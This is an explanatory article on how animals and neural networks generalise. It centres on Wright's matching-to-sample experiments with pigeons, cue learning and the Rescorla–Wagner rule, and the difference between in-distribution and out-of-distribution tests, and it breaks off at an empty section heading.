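# Cues, Rules and Concepts: Levels of Generalisation and How to Test for Them

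## One right answer, several things a learner may have learned

Generalisation means using past cases to respond to new ones. Psychologists study it in animals and people, and computer scientists study it in neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. In both fields, a learner can reach the same correct answers in different ways. It may have memorised the cases, or it may respond to a single feature of them, follow a set of narrow rules or one broad rule, or have a concept that it can also use elsewhere. Most of these can produce good marks in training, so experimenters have to test the learner on carefully chosen new cases to find out what it has learned.

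In a task psychologists call matching to sample, a pigeon sees a cartoon duck in the middle of a screen and pecks it. A second duck then appears on one side and an apple on the other. Pecking the second duck brings grain, and pecking the apple brings nothing. On other trials the middle picture is the apple or a bunch of grapes, and the pigeon must again pick the same picture from the two at the sides. The middle picture is called the sample, and the side pictures are called the comparisons. Wright used these three cartoons in *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample*.

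Three pictures give only 12 possible displays (3 × 2 × 2), because there are three samples, two possible wrong options for each, and two positions for the correct option (left or right). Suppose that after some weeks of training on all 12, the pigeon chooses correctly on 90% of trials. What has it learned?

The bird could have memorised the displays. It could learn to peck left when it sees a duck in the middle, a duck on the left and an apple on the right, then learn the correct response to each of the other eleven displays in the same way. It would not need to register that two of the pictures are alike. This is configural learning, in which the learner treats each whole display as a single pattern and learns which response goes with it.

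The bird could instead have learned three conditional rules: if the sample is a duck, choose the duck; if it is an apple, choose the apple; if it is grapes, choose the grapes. A bird with these rules does divide the display into separate pictures, but each rule applies to only one picture.

Or it could have learned one general rule, "choose the picture that matches". The name of the task suggests this answer, and Wright remarks that people had more or less taken it for granted. But Carter and Werner, in *Complex learning and information processing by pigeons*, had already set out three models of how a pigeon might learn such tasks, and these correspond closely to the three possibilities here.

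We can't tell from the 90% score which of these a bird has learned. A bird that has memorised ten of the twelve displays and guesses on the other two will average 92%. A bird that has learned the general rule, but has a lapse of attention on one trial in five and guesses, will average 90%, and so will a bird with the three conditional rules and the same lapses. The mistakes might help, since the first bird's would all fall on two displays and the others' could fall on any. But mistakes become rarer as training goes on, and at 100% there are none to compare.

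More training on the same twelve displays cannot fix this, because the memorised patterns, the three rules and the one rule all lead to the same peck on every display. Any reward that strengthens one would have strengthened either of the others just as much.

We can rule out some simpler possibilities because they would make the bird right only half the time. A bird that always pecks left is right on six of the twelve displays. A bird that always pecks the duck when it can is right on the four displays where the duck is the sample and wrong on the four where the duck is the wrong option. It has to guess on the remaining four, so it also gets six right on average. The left position and the duck are both cues, which are features of the situation that control the response, whether or not the experimenter intended them to. Experimenters balance their displays so that following such cues works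 no better than guessing, but they can do this only for cues that somebody has thought of.

### Levels as ranges of new cases

The three pigeons respond differently once the display is new. An experimenter could train each bird on only six of the twelve displays and hold back the other six (as in Wright's experiment), then test it on those six and on cartoons it has never seen.

| What the pigeon has learned | Items to learn for all 12 displays | Withheld arrangements of duck, apple and grapes | Entirely new pictures |
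|---|---|---|---|
| The response to each display | 12 | Guessing, 50% | Guessing, 50% |
| A conditional rule for each sample | 3 | As good as in training | Guessing, 50% |
| The general rule "choose the match" | 1 | As good as in training | As good as in training |

The last two columns define a level of generalisation, which is the range of new cases to which the performance should extend, given what the learner has learned. The memorised displays extend to no new cases. The conditional rules extend to every display with a familiar sample, including some with an unfamiliar picture. For example, a bird with the duck rule should still choose the duck when the other option is a candle it has never seen. The general rule extends to any picture the bird can see properly. Wright likewise distinguishes the learning of a general rule from other learning by its "range and degree of generalization".

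The middle column matters too, because the amount to be learned grows at a very different rate for each of the three ways of learning. With *n* pictures there are 2*n*(*n* − 1) displays to memorise, *n* conditional rules, and still one general rule. Ten pictures therefore give 180 displays but only ten conditional rules. Memorising is a sensible way to deal with twelve displays but a poor one for thousands, so the size of the training set may well affect what a learner picks up.

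Defined this way, a level describes how a particular learner performs on a particular task after particular training, not what a species or type of machine can do in general. The same pigeon might be at one level with three cartoons and at another with three hundred. Older research on animal intelligence instead asked which species have a given ability. Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007), in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, argue that a definite answer to that question depends on the animals' strategy and the test procedure. If they are right, one group's failure under one procedure is weak evidence about pigeons in general.

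In some tasks, one of the levels is unavailable. In symbolic matching, the correct comparison looks nothing like the sample, so a rule about matching can't help. For example, the pigeon experiment in *The effect of age on delay performance and associative learning tasks* paired an elephant with candy and a fish with a sandwich. The birds had to learn either the four pairs or the 24 displays those pairs produce (4 samples × 3 wrong options × 2 positions).

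### Reward training and transfer tests

Animals can't be given instructions, so an experimenter who wants a pigeon to match pictures can only reward some pecks and not others, and wait for the rewarded ones to become more frequent. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, and it is also common outside the laboratory. Macmillan's *4.2 Operant Conditioning* gives the example of a dog that rubs against the door to be let out.

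Wright's procedure is a good example. The bird saw a sample picture and had to peck it 1, 10 or 20 times, depending on its group, before the two choice pictures appeared. A fourth group didn't have to peck the sample and saw all three pictures at once. After a correct choice, a device put four or five wheat seeds on top of the chosen picture. After a wrong one, the chamber went dark for eight seconds and the same trial was repeated. In one of his two experiments, a bird finished training only when it was at least 70% correct on each of its six training displays for two sessions in a row. A bird can't meet that criterion by knowing four displays well and guessing at two, but it can meet it either by memorising all six or by learning a rule.

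In simultaneous matching to sample, which *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure* describes for use with fish, the sample stays in view while the animal chooses. In delayed matching to sample, it disappears before the animal chooses, so the animal has to remember it.

The other standard task is same/different. The learner sees two items and reports whether they are the same, for example by pecking the lower picture for "same" and a white box for "different". For some purposes this is closer to a pure judgement of sameness, since the screen shows only one pair and there is no second option to compare it with. But correct answers are still ambiguous, because an animal could learn the response to each pair separately. Eight pictures make 64 ordered pairs, 8 same and 56 different, so it would have to learn 64 responses.

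A transfer test uses cases withheld from training, chosen so that the different levels lead to different results. The table includes two such tests, one with withheld arrangements and one with new cartoons. A bird that does well on both has a general rule, while one that does well on the withheld arrangements but guesses on the new cartoons has conditional rules. If a bird guesses on both, Wright infers configural learning, though he calls this more or less "default" evidence because the bird learned the task somehow and the other two explanations have failed.

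Wright mixed a few test trials in with the familiar ones in each session. He showed each new cartoon only once, because by a second showing the bird may have learned something about it. Each bird had 50 trials with new cartoons. A bird that only guessed would usually get between 18 and 32 of them right, so a score of 60% from a single bird would be very little evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

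Testing with new items can also make a learner's rule look less general or more general than it is. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, points out that pigeons tend to be afraid of new things, so a bird may do badly with new pictures out of fear, whatever rule it has learned. (The withheld arrangements avoid this problem because every picture in them is an old one.) The same review also warns that birds trained to match red and green may do well with blue and yellow because they treat the new colours as similar to the old ones. Test items have to be new in the respect that separates the levels, and it is not always easy to be sure that they are.

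### How networks learn, and what counts as new for them

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. Nobody writes down the rule the network should follow. In the basic case, an example goes in, the units pass numbers from layer to layer, and an answer comes out. If the answer is wrong, a training algorithm changes the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. The process then repeats with the next example.

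Developers usually train large models in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, they run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound to produce a base model with a broad stock of information. They then fine-tune this model with further training, for instance on a large collection of radiological images, or with positive feedback for outputs they want and negative feedback for those they do not. This only partly resembles the pigeon's training, but in both cases the feedback depends on the answer, so two networks that give the same answer for different reasons receive the same feedback.

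Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe machine learning's standard precaution against memorising in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers split their data at random into a training set and a test set, train the network on the first, and score it on the second. Because the split is random, the test cases are new but of the same kind as the training cases. This is an in-distribution test (often called "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed"). An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ systematically from the training data.

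The matching task shows how limited the first kind of test is. Suppose a network learns to match 100 pictures, which make 19,800 displays, and the researcher withholds a random tenth of them. A network that has merely stored the training displays will fail the test. But each picture is the sample in 198 displays, and about nine-tenths of those remain in the training set, so a network with 100 conditional rules will pass as easily as one with the general rule. Only an out-of-distribution test, using pictures from outside the hundred, can distinguish the two. With the pigeon's three pictures, a random split is weaker still. If the researcher splits the record of trials rather than the list of displays, all twelve displays will almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, and even a learner that has only memorised the displays will pass. Geirhos and colleagues conclude more generally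 that in-distribution tests cannot distinguish between rules that all succeed on such data. They call a rule a shortcut if it passes these tests but fails out of distribution.

"Out of distribution" always means out of some particular distribution, and a pretrained model has at least two, one from pretraining and one from fine-tuning. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of work on language models, therefore distinguishes pretraining, fine-tuning and test data. A test item can be new relative to the fine-tuning data but already present in the pretraining data. *Contextures* (2025), a work on the theory of such models, goes further and claims that pretraining sets are now so large that a test sample is very unlikely to be missing from them. This is too strong, since a newly drawn cartoon is in no pretraining set, but it is often hard to be sure that a test item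 is new. Wright could be confident that his pigeons had never seen his new cartoons, whereas someone who tests a large language model on a famous puzzle can't be confident that the puzzle was missing from its training data.

### The word "concept"

Papers on animal learning use the word "concept" in different senses, so two papers can both report "concept learning" and have found quite different things. Wright defines an abstract concept as "a rule for accurately dealing with new stimuli", and many papers follow him in saying that an animal has learned an abstract concept when it matches new pictures as well as old ones. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues use the word more widely. They include classes that animals form from shared visible attributes, such as pictures of trees, and classes whose members go together only by association. *Cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus perform above chance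 in a “matching-to-sample” experiment* lists four types of abstract concept learning, from recognising chairs or flowers up to analogy. Wright would call the first of these category learning and exclude it from the discussion.

From here on, "general rule" refers to what many of these papers call an abstract concept, a single rule about a relation that covers items the learner has never seen. "Concept" is reserved for a class or relation that the learner can use beyond the task in which it learned it, though the exact criterion is disputed. For example, suppose a pigeon can match any picture it is shown but fails when the task changes to pecking a white box for "different". It has learned the general rule for matching, but there is not yet reason to credit it with the concept of sameness.

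## Cues: learning about features and similarity

A pigeon that has learned to peck a yellow-green light will also peck a slightly greener one that it has never seen. In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured this effect in four groups of pigeons, each trained to peck a small disc lit with a single wavelength (530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres, which people see as running from green to orange). Pecks brought grain at unpredictable intervals, because a pigeon trained this way keeps pecking for a good while after the grain stops. They then stopped the grain and showed the birds a range of other wavelengths. The birds pecked most at or near the colour they knew, and less and less as the light moved away in either direction. Plotted against wavelength, the pecks form a hill-shaped curve called the generalisation gradient.

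The birds weren't simply failing to see the difference. Stevenson (1966), in *Stimulus generalization*, taught 24 pigeons to peck at 550 nanometres and not at 574, which they could not have learned if the two looked the same. When she then tested some of them with colours around 550, they pecked most at 538 and 544, although they had never been fed for pecking at either. The usual explanation of this "peak shift" is that the unrewarded colour has its own gradient, of what Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Summary* calls inhibition. This reduces pecking more at 550 than at 540, so the peak moves away from 574.

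According to Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958), pecking declines in proportion to the difference in wavelength, which would give the hill straight sides. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, argued that the sides are curved, and that the curve has the same form for stimuli of every kind:

*g*(*d*) = e^(−*kd*)

In this formula, *g* is the probability that a response learned to one stimulus carries over to another, *d* is the psychological distance between them, meaning how different they are for the learner, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. If one step of distance halves the probability, *k* is about 0.69, and two steps leave 25% of the original probability and three leave 12.5%. Each step removes the same fraction of what was left, whereas on a straight line each step would remove the same amount.

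Researchers cannot measure *d* directly, so they estimate it by multidimensional scaling, which places the stimuli as points in a space so that pairs with more generalisation between them lie closer together. The procedure requires only that generalisation fall as distance grows, not that the fall be exponential, so the shape of the curve is a finding even though the distances are estimated from the generalisation data.

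Shepard also derived the shape of the generalisation curve. An animal that has eaten one good berry can expect similar berries to be good, but it doesn't know how wide the range of good berries is. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, call this unknown range a "consequential" region. Suppose the range of good sizes is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8 millimetres wide, and equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry. A berry 1 millimetre larger has no chance of falling inside the narrowest range, and chances of 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 for the others, which gives an average of 53%. The average is 31% for a berry 2 millimetres larger and 13% for one 4 millimetres larger. These averages fall quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly like an exponential curve.

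The law has held in some unlikely cases. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, bees' responses followed it for both distance from a landmark and direction to it. But *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out that the law's original form covers only generalisation from one familiar stimulus to one new one. A pigeon in training usually encounters many stimuli, each with several features, and only some of the stimuli bring food. To predict what it will do next, we also need to know how each feature gains or loses influence.

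### How value collects on the best cues

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the best-known rule for this in 1972. After each trial, the value of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

*V* is the cue's value (psychologists say "associative strength"), or how strongly it leads the animal to expect food, and Δ*V* is the change in *V*. α is how noticeable the cue is, and β is how fast the animal learns about this reward. λ is the most value that the outcome can support, for example 1 when food comes and 0 when it doesn't. Σ*V* is the sum of the values of all the cues present, so the term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

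Suppose a pigeon gets food for pictures that show branches and something green, but no food for pictures that show only something green. Let αβ be 0.4 for both cues, and let both cues start with an associative strength of zero.

| Trial | Cues present | Food | Expected (Σ*V*) | Error (λ − Σ*V*) | Value of branches afterwards | Value of green afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Branches, green | Yes | 0 | +1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
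| 2 | Green | No | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Branches, green | Yes | 0.64 | +0.36 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The first trial gives both cues the same value because nothing yet separates them. The second lowers only the value of green. The third raises it a little. If the two kinds of trial keep alternating, the value of branches will approach 1 and the value of green will approach 0. The bird ends up relying on the feature that best predicts food.

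Cues compete because they share one prediction error. Leon Kamin found that if a light already predicts the outcome and the experimenter then adds a tone, the animal learns little or nothing about the tone. This effect is called blocking. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the light has already reduced the error to zero, so no error remains to drive learning about the tone. An accidental cue that predicts reward well can therefore keep an animal from learning the cue the experimenter intended.

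Competition can be stronger than the rule predicts. Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, describe an experiment in which pigeons had five equally informative cues and needed all of them for a perfect score. One of the five never came to control the birds' behaviour, although they learned it without particular difficulty when it was the only cue. The rule also fails to explain, for instance, why animals are slow to learn about a stimulus they have already met many times without consequence. It is still a useful first model of how a learner with no rules or concepts might sort very complicated things.

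### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking when a colour slide contained a person. The people varied widely in number, posture, dress and distance, and some slides showed only part of a body. Lea and Wills report that the birds reached high accuracy within a few sessions of 80 slides. They also did well with slides they had never seen. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) quotes Herrnstein and Loveland's conclusion that an animal readily forms "a broad and complex concept" when the situation demands one.

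Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, repeated the experiment with 11 pigeons and three other categories. Four birds learned to peck at pictures with trees, three at pictures with water, and four at pictures of one woman, taken on and off over about a year. Each category had between 1,600 and 1,840 pictures, half of which did not show the tree, water or woman. The pictures were hard to classify, since the water ranged from the Atlantic seen from the air to small puddles, the pictures without trees included a stalk of celery, and those without the woman included her husband wearing her scarf.

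After about 75 sessions, the birds had ten sessions with only new pictures. For each session, the experimenters calculated the chance that a picture from the rewarded category drew faster pecking than one from outside it. Guessing would give 50% and perfect sorting 100%. The average of the birds' median scores was 85% for trees and 79% each for water and the woman, no worse than in training.

Soto and Wasserman (2014) argue in *Mechanisms of object recognition* that shared features can explain these results, while memorised pictures can't. Any photograph has many visual features, some found in most pictures of trees and others in only one or two. When a tree picture brings food, all of its features gain value, but the common ones do so repeatedly. On this account, the bird pecks at a new tree picture because it contains many of these common features, so most of what the bird responds to is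 already familiar.

The account fits several other findings that Soto and Wasserman review. Pigeons trained with more pictures per category learn more slowly but do better with new pictures, presumably because no feature peculiar to one picture gains much value. Pigeons can learn "pseudocategories", in which the experimenter assigns pictures to groups at random, but they take longer because the common features no longer help. Pigeons usually do slightly worse with new pictures than with old ones, because the old pictures' individual features have value as well. Herrnstein and colleagues saw no such drop, perhaps because their birds drew on a pool of 500 to 700 pictures and saw each one rarely.

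Transfer to new photographs does not by itself show that a pigeon has a concept of a tree. Pusch and colleagues report that pigeons have learned to tell cubist from impressionist paintings and benign from malignant breast tissue. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, pigeons learned to sort ultrasound videos of the heart, though even the fastest bird needed 42 daily sessions. It would be odd to credit them with a concept of cubism or heart disease, and the same kind of training taught pigeons to sort pictures of trees.

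Herrnstein and colleagues had considered and rejected this kind of explanation. They looked through hundreds of their own pictures and could not begin to list what the trees had in common. A tree did not have to be green, leafy, woody or vertical for the pigeons to recognise it, and any of these features could appear in a picture without a tree.

This is less of a problem for a sum of cues than it seems. Suppose green, leafy texture, branching lines and a trunk are worth 0.3 each, and the bird pecks when the total reaches 0.6. Any two of the four are enough, so no single feature is necessary or sufficient. The celery is harder to explain, because it is green and leafy and so reaches 0.6. The bird will peck at it unless something else in the picture, such as the pale stalk, has a negative value. Herrnstein and colleagues suggested that pigeons respond to features in combination, with the green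 on the leaves and the wood in the branching parts. A defender of the feature account can call each combination a feature in its own right, but unless someone names the features in advance, the account will fit any result.

This complaint is fair, and Soto and Wasserman's model partly answers it. The model uses a layered network, loosely based on the visual system, to extract features from the images themselves, so its predictions can be proved wrong. Pusch and colleagues report that it reproduces most of what pigeons do in sorting tasks.

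A different kind of experiment gives better evidence that pigeons can go beyond appearance. Pigeons first learn to give the same response to two categories that look nothing alike. Soto and Wasserman report that if the pigeons then learn something new with pictures from one category, it carries over to the other. Shared visual features can't explain this, though a shared association with the first response might. Herrnstein himself later ranked open-ended categories one step below concepts on a five-level scale.

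### Finding the cue

A famous example of an unintended cue comes from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof the right number of times. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was not cheating, and Hans could answer other people's questions too. But Hans mostly failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, or fitted the horse with large blinkers so that he could not see the questioner. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that they leaned forward slightly when the tapping was due to start and straightened up, without realising it, when it reached the right number. He could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose.

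Pfungst's blinkers are an example of cue removal, in which the experimenter takes away the suspected cue and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. If performance collapses, the learner was relying on that cue. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013), in *Categorization of birds, mammals, and chimeras by pigeons*, did the same with pictures. Their five pigeons had learned to peck at old line drawings of birds but not of mammals. The pigeons sorted the animals as well as before when the experimenters erased the scenery, but when only the scenery was left, they did poorly on familiar drawings and could not sort new ones.

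Another test sets two cues in conflict. Cook and colleagues drew some creatures with a mammal's head and a bird's body, and others with a bird's head and a mammal's body. The pigeons pecked at the bird-bodied creatures about as much as at ordinary birds and treated the mammal-bodied ones much like mammals, so the body controlled their choice. Giving birds four legs or mammals two made little difference.

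Most of the birds in these drawings stood at a slant, while most of the mammals were horizontal. Tests with rotated figures suggested that the pigeons relied mainly on this unplanned difference, though probably on other cues as well. In an earlier experiment, in 1990, Cook and his co-workers had mirrored the drawings or turned them upside down, found no effect, and concluded that orientation was unimportant. But a removal test can rule out only the cues it removes, and both changes left the slanted bodies slanted and the horizontal ones horizontal.

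Removing a cue may also remove more than the experimenter wants. When Cook and colleagues filled in the figures with a uniform shade, the slant remained, but three of the five pigeons could no longer sort them. Perhaps those pigeons also needed the detail inside the outline, or the filled shapes were too strange. Conflict tests have a different weakness, because the cue an animal follows can depend on how it was trained. Soto and Wasserman describe a test in which people appeared against backgrounds that had been paired with the opposite outcome in training. Pigeons that had earned food for pictures of people responded to the person rather than the background, while those that had earned food for pictures without people showed no preference.

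Experimenters can also leave the pictures intact and check whether accuracy rises and falls with similarity to the training items. A learner that relies on cues should do worse as the familiar features drop out, whereas one with a general rule should not. Pigeons trained on people also responded to dolls, apes and other animals, and their response rates depended on how many features these shared with people. Researchers can sometimes find out which features matter by measuring them and relating them to response rates. Lea and Wills did this with pigeons that had learned to sort letters of the alphabet, and found that two of twelve features, the letter's total area and the height of its centre of gravity, had far more influence than the rest. Pigeons that sorted male from female faces relied mainly on texture, as image-recognition networks often do.

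### Why cues cannot solve matching

Summed cues can work well with photographs, but they fail on the 12 displays of duck, apple and grapes, because each side picture and each position is right exactly as often as it is wrong. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the value of each of the three pictures would therefore settle at about half that of a guaranteed reward, and the bird would have to guess.

No other values would do better. Suppose the bird adds the value of each side picture to the value of its position and pecks the side with the higher total. If the duck has a value of 0.6, the apple 0.5, the left side 0.1 and the right side 0, then a duck on the left totals 0.7 and an apple on the right totals 0.5, so the bird pecks left. That is correct when the sample is the duck and wrong when it is the apple. Values that favour the right side would reverse this. The sample's own value can't help,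 because it adds the same amount to both totals. The 12 displays form six pairs that differ only in the sample, and the bird gets exactly one display right in each pair, so it scores 50% whatever the values are.

If we also let the picture in the middle push the bird towards one side, some sets of values get nine of the twelve displays right, but none does better. With the duck on the left and the apple on the right, a duck in the middle must push the bird to the left more strongly than an apple in the middle does. When the two side pictures change places, the duck must push to the left less strongly than the apple. No set of values can meet both conditions, so any set gives the wrong choice on at least one of the four displays with these side pictures. The same holds for the other two pairings. The highest possible score is therefore 75%, and a pigeon that scores 90% has learned more than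 the values of separate pictures and positions.

One remedy is to treat a combination, such as a duck in the middle with a duck at the side, as a cue with its own value. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* describes a network that learns about single features and pairs of features together, and its generalisation gradient is still roughly exponential. Three cartoons give nine pairings of a sample with a side picture. Choosing the side picture brings food in the three matching pairings and never in the other six, so the Rescorla–Wagner rule can now solve all 12 displays. But the value of the duck–duck pairing does not help the bird when the sample is a candle.

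## Conditional rules: memorised displays and if–then responses

Separate cues cannot explain a score of 90% on the 12 displays, so the bird must have learned something about which pictures go together. In their 1978 review, Carter and Werner called the three possible explanations stimulus configuration learning (the bird memorises the displays), the multiple-rule model (it learns an if–then rule for each sample) and concept learning (it learns one general rule).

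Researchers who reviewed the experiments published at the time concluded that pigeons learn a set of rules, one for each sample. Most in the field still accepted this when Wright designed an experiment to test it. He expected to confirm it, but his first pigeons did not learn this way.

### The case for if–then rules

The idea goes back to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who argued in 1950 that a pigeon doing a matching task learns simple chains, such as seeing red in the middle and then pecking red at the side. Zentall, Peng and Mueller (2022), in *Pigeons learn two matching tasks, two nonmatching tasks, or one of each*, point out that, if so, the bird should learn nothing about the wrong option, and it should not matter that the sample and the right choice look alike.

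Cumming and Berryman tested this in 1961. They taught pigeons to match red, green and blue, then replaced every blue with yellow. When the sample was red or green and yellow was the wrong option, the birds did as well as before. When yellow was the sample, their accuracy fell to chance. Birds that had learned one rule each for red, green and blue would do this, because those rules don't involve the wrong option and none of them covers yellow.

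But pigeons tend to avoid new colours, as Zentall and Hogan objected in 1974. A bird that avoids yellow will be right whenever yellow is the wrong option, whatever it has learned, and will do badly whenever yellow is the right one. Avoidance can't fully explain the results, because on its own it would have pushed the birds below chance with yellow samples. They seem to have been drawn towards the matching colour as well.

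Other evidence came from how fast pigeons learn. If sameness helps them, they should learn ordinary matching faster than symbolic matching, where the right choice looks nothing like the sample. Carter and Eckerman compared the two in 1975, using colours and tilted lines. Pigeons find lines harder to tell apart than colours, so the experimenters adjusted the learning times for this. Symbolic matching then proved no harder than ordinary matching.

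Zentall and colleagues thought this comparison was rather indirect, so they tried another. They gave 24 pigeons two tasks at once, one with red and green and one with yellow and blue. Some birds had to choose the matching colour in both tasks, some the non-matching colour in both, and some the matching colour in one task and the non-matching colour in the other. A bird learning a single general rule should have found the mixed assignment harder. All three groups learned at about the same rate and reached high accuracy within about 15 sessions.

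So sameness seems to help pigeons little while they are learning. This doesn't show that they learn if–then rules, because a bird that memorises whole displays doesn't use sameness either, and it will also fail when the sample is new. None of these experiments could distinguish a pigeon with three rules from one with twelve memorised displays. The debate was mostly about whether pigeons had one rule or several.

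### Transfer between similar colours

Pigeons trained with some colours often do fairly well with others, which was a problem for Carter and Werner. In 1974, for example, Zentall and Hogan trained pigeons with red and green and then switched them to yellow and blue. Half of the birds kept the same task, and half changed from matching to non-matching or the reverse. The birds that kept the same task were more accurate with the new colours, as if they had learned a general rule.

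Carter and Werner explained such results with a coding hypothesis, in which each sample produces an internal response, or code, in the pigeon. The experimenter usually cannot see this code, but it determines which side the bird pecks. A new colour may call up the code of an old one. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reports that pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red, and blue as similar to green. A yellow sample would then call up the code for red, and the bird would peck whichever side colour looked more like red. If the choices were yellow and blue, it would peck yellow, matching correctly without any rule about matching. For the same reason, a bird trained on non-matching would choose wrongly if the experimenter switched it to matching.

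To get round this, Zentall and Hogan trained pigeons with a circle and a plus sign in 1976 and tested them with red and green, since a circle is not much like either colour. Birds that kept the same task still learned faster with the new stimuli than birds that switched tasks, though by a smaller margin. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* objects that pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly in any case. This would explain fast learning in general, but not why one group was faster than the other. Wright mentions a better objection, which is that Wilson, Mackintosh and Boakes showed in 1985 that factors other than a matching concept can produce this kind of advantage.

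In 1980, Schrier and Thompson also criticised the review, arguing that Carter and Werner had omitted relevant work, some of which supported the single-rule model, at least in primates. This is a fair warning against assuming that all animals match the way pigeons do, but it leaves open what pigeons learn.

### Wright's split-set experiment

Wright's test with withheld arrangements of familiar pictures could separate if–then rules from memorised displays, but it requires at least three pictures. Duck and apple alone make four displays, and a bird could solve any two of them with a single cue. Depending on the two chosen, it could always peck the same picture, always peck the same side, or go left for one sample and right for the other. With duck, apple and grapes, Wright could divide the 12 displays into two sets of six. In each set, every picture was the sample twice, the right choice once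 on each side, and the wrong choice once on each side. Wright trained some birds on one set and tested them on the other, and did the reverse for the rest.

Balancing a set in this way does not guarantee that a bird must use the sample. Suppose the six training displays always reward the duck over the apple, the apple over the grapes, and the grapes over the duck. That set is balanced, but a bird could solve it from the side pictures alone. Such a bird would get all six withheld displays wrong, because they show the same pairs of side pictures with the other picture correct. Wright's birds never did that badly, so we can set this possibility aside.

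His first birds had to peck the sample once before the side pictures appeared. They learned their six displays but performed at chance on the other six, which left him "absolutely shocked". They were also at chance with new cartoons. Two more pigeons, which had to peck the sample ten times, did somewhat better on both tests. Two that had to peck it 20 times did as well on both tests as in training. Finally, two birds saw all three pictures at once and did not have to peck the sample. They took longer to learn and did not transfer.

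Wright then enlarged each of the four groups to six birds and repeated the experiment with four new birds per group. In the repetition, which he published in 1997 as *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies*, each training display appeared equally often in every session, and each bird had to do well on all six displays rather than reach 80% overall. None of the 24 birds in the first experiment would have met this criterion. Each new bird then had ten test sessions that included the six withheld displays once each, followed by the 50 trials with new cartoons.

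The table gives the predictions of the three models and the results of the stricter experiment.

| | Six trained displays | Six untrained displays | New cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: memorised displays | High | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction: if–then rules | High | As high as trained | 50% |
| Prediction: one general rule | High | As high as trained | As high as trained |
| Result: 0 pecks at the sample | High | Little or no transfer | Little or no transfer |
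| Result: 1 peck | High | Little or no transfer | Little or no transfer |
| Result: 10 pecks | 78% | About as on new cartoons | 66% |
| Result: 20 pecks | About 80% | About the same | 80% |

The birds that pecked the sample once or not at all matched the prediction for memorised displays, and those that pecked it 20 times matched the prediction for a general rule. No group matched the prediction for if–then rules, the result most researchers would have expected. The ten-peck group in the first experiment came closest, doing about as well on the untrained displays as on the trained ones and somewhat worse on new cartoons. Even those birds were above chance with new cartoons, so they can't have learned only if–then rules.

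The ten-peck birds in the stricter experiment scored 60%, 66%, 68% and 70% with new cartoons. With only 50 trials each, four birds of equal ability would typically differ by about this much, so the 66% average does not come from two birds that had the general rule and two that were guessing. A bird would average roughly 66% if it compared the pictures on a third of the trials and guessed on the rest. Wright's explanation is that these birds had partly learned the relation and partly memorised the displays, which would also account for their higher score of 78% on the trained displays.

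The argument for memorising works by elimination, but Wright also describes unpublished tests that support it more directly. In one, he turned the duck upside down. The birds that had seemed to memorise displays fell to chance, even when the duck was only the wrong option. In that case, a bird using an if–then rule should still have pecked the apple when it saw an apple in the middle. The 20-peck birds had no trouble with the upside-down duck. Changing the colour of the duck's beak, or making it face the other way, had much less effect on the memorisers, so they seem to have learned the overall look of the display rather than every detail.

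In another test, two pigeons learned to treat a whole display as a single sample. They had to choose a candle after duck–duck–apple and a bicycle after apple–duck–duck, and the correct choices for two other displays were a lobster and a book. This shows that pigeons can learn a display as a unit, though they may not do so whenever they match. Their memory would easily allow it, since pigeons can memorise at least 320 photographs.

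### Why pecking might matter

A few more pecks at the sample turn a bird that memorises displays into one that uses a general rule, which is odd because the pecks add no information about which choice is right. Wright suggests that pecking the sample many times draws the bird's attention to it, so the bird sees separate pictures instead of a single display. When the bird then pecks the right choice, it may notice that it is pecking the same picture again.

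But pecking takes time. A bird that has to peck 20 times sees the sample displayed alone for longer than a bird that pecks once, and a bird in the no-peck group never sees it displayed alone. The effect might come from the extra looking rather than the pecking. An experiment could separate the two by making some birds wait while the sample is on the screen, without having to peck it.

Forty pecks worked less well than 20 for two further pigeons that Wright trained. They learned about as fast as the 20-peck birds but scored only 70% and 66% with new cartoons. The second bird was right on 82% of trials with the trained displays and 73% with the untrained ones, so it had probably memorised some displays. Perhaps in a long run of pecks each peck becomes the signal for the next, and the picture loses its influence. Or Wright may have tested these birds too early, because he raised the requirement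 gradually over 17 sessions, which left only five or seven sessions at the full 40.

Memorising may even help a bird learn the general rule, by letting it get the right answers often enough to notice what they have in common. As evidence, Wright cites earlier pigeons that were trained with so many pictures that displays hardly ever recurred. They needed about ten times as much training as his 20-peck birds. This is suggestive, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Wright proposes testing birds with new pictures during training to see whether memorising comes first.

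### How well the result has held up

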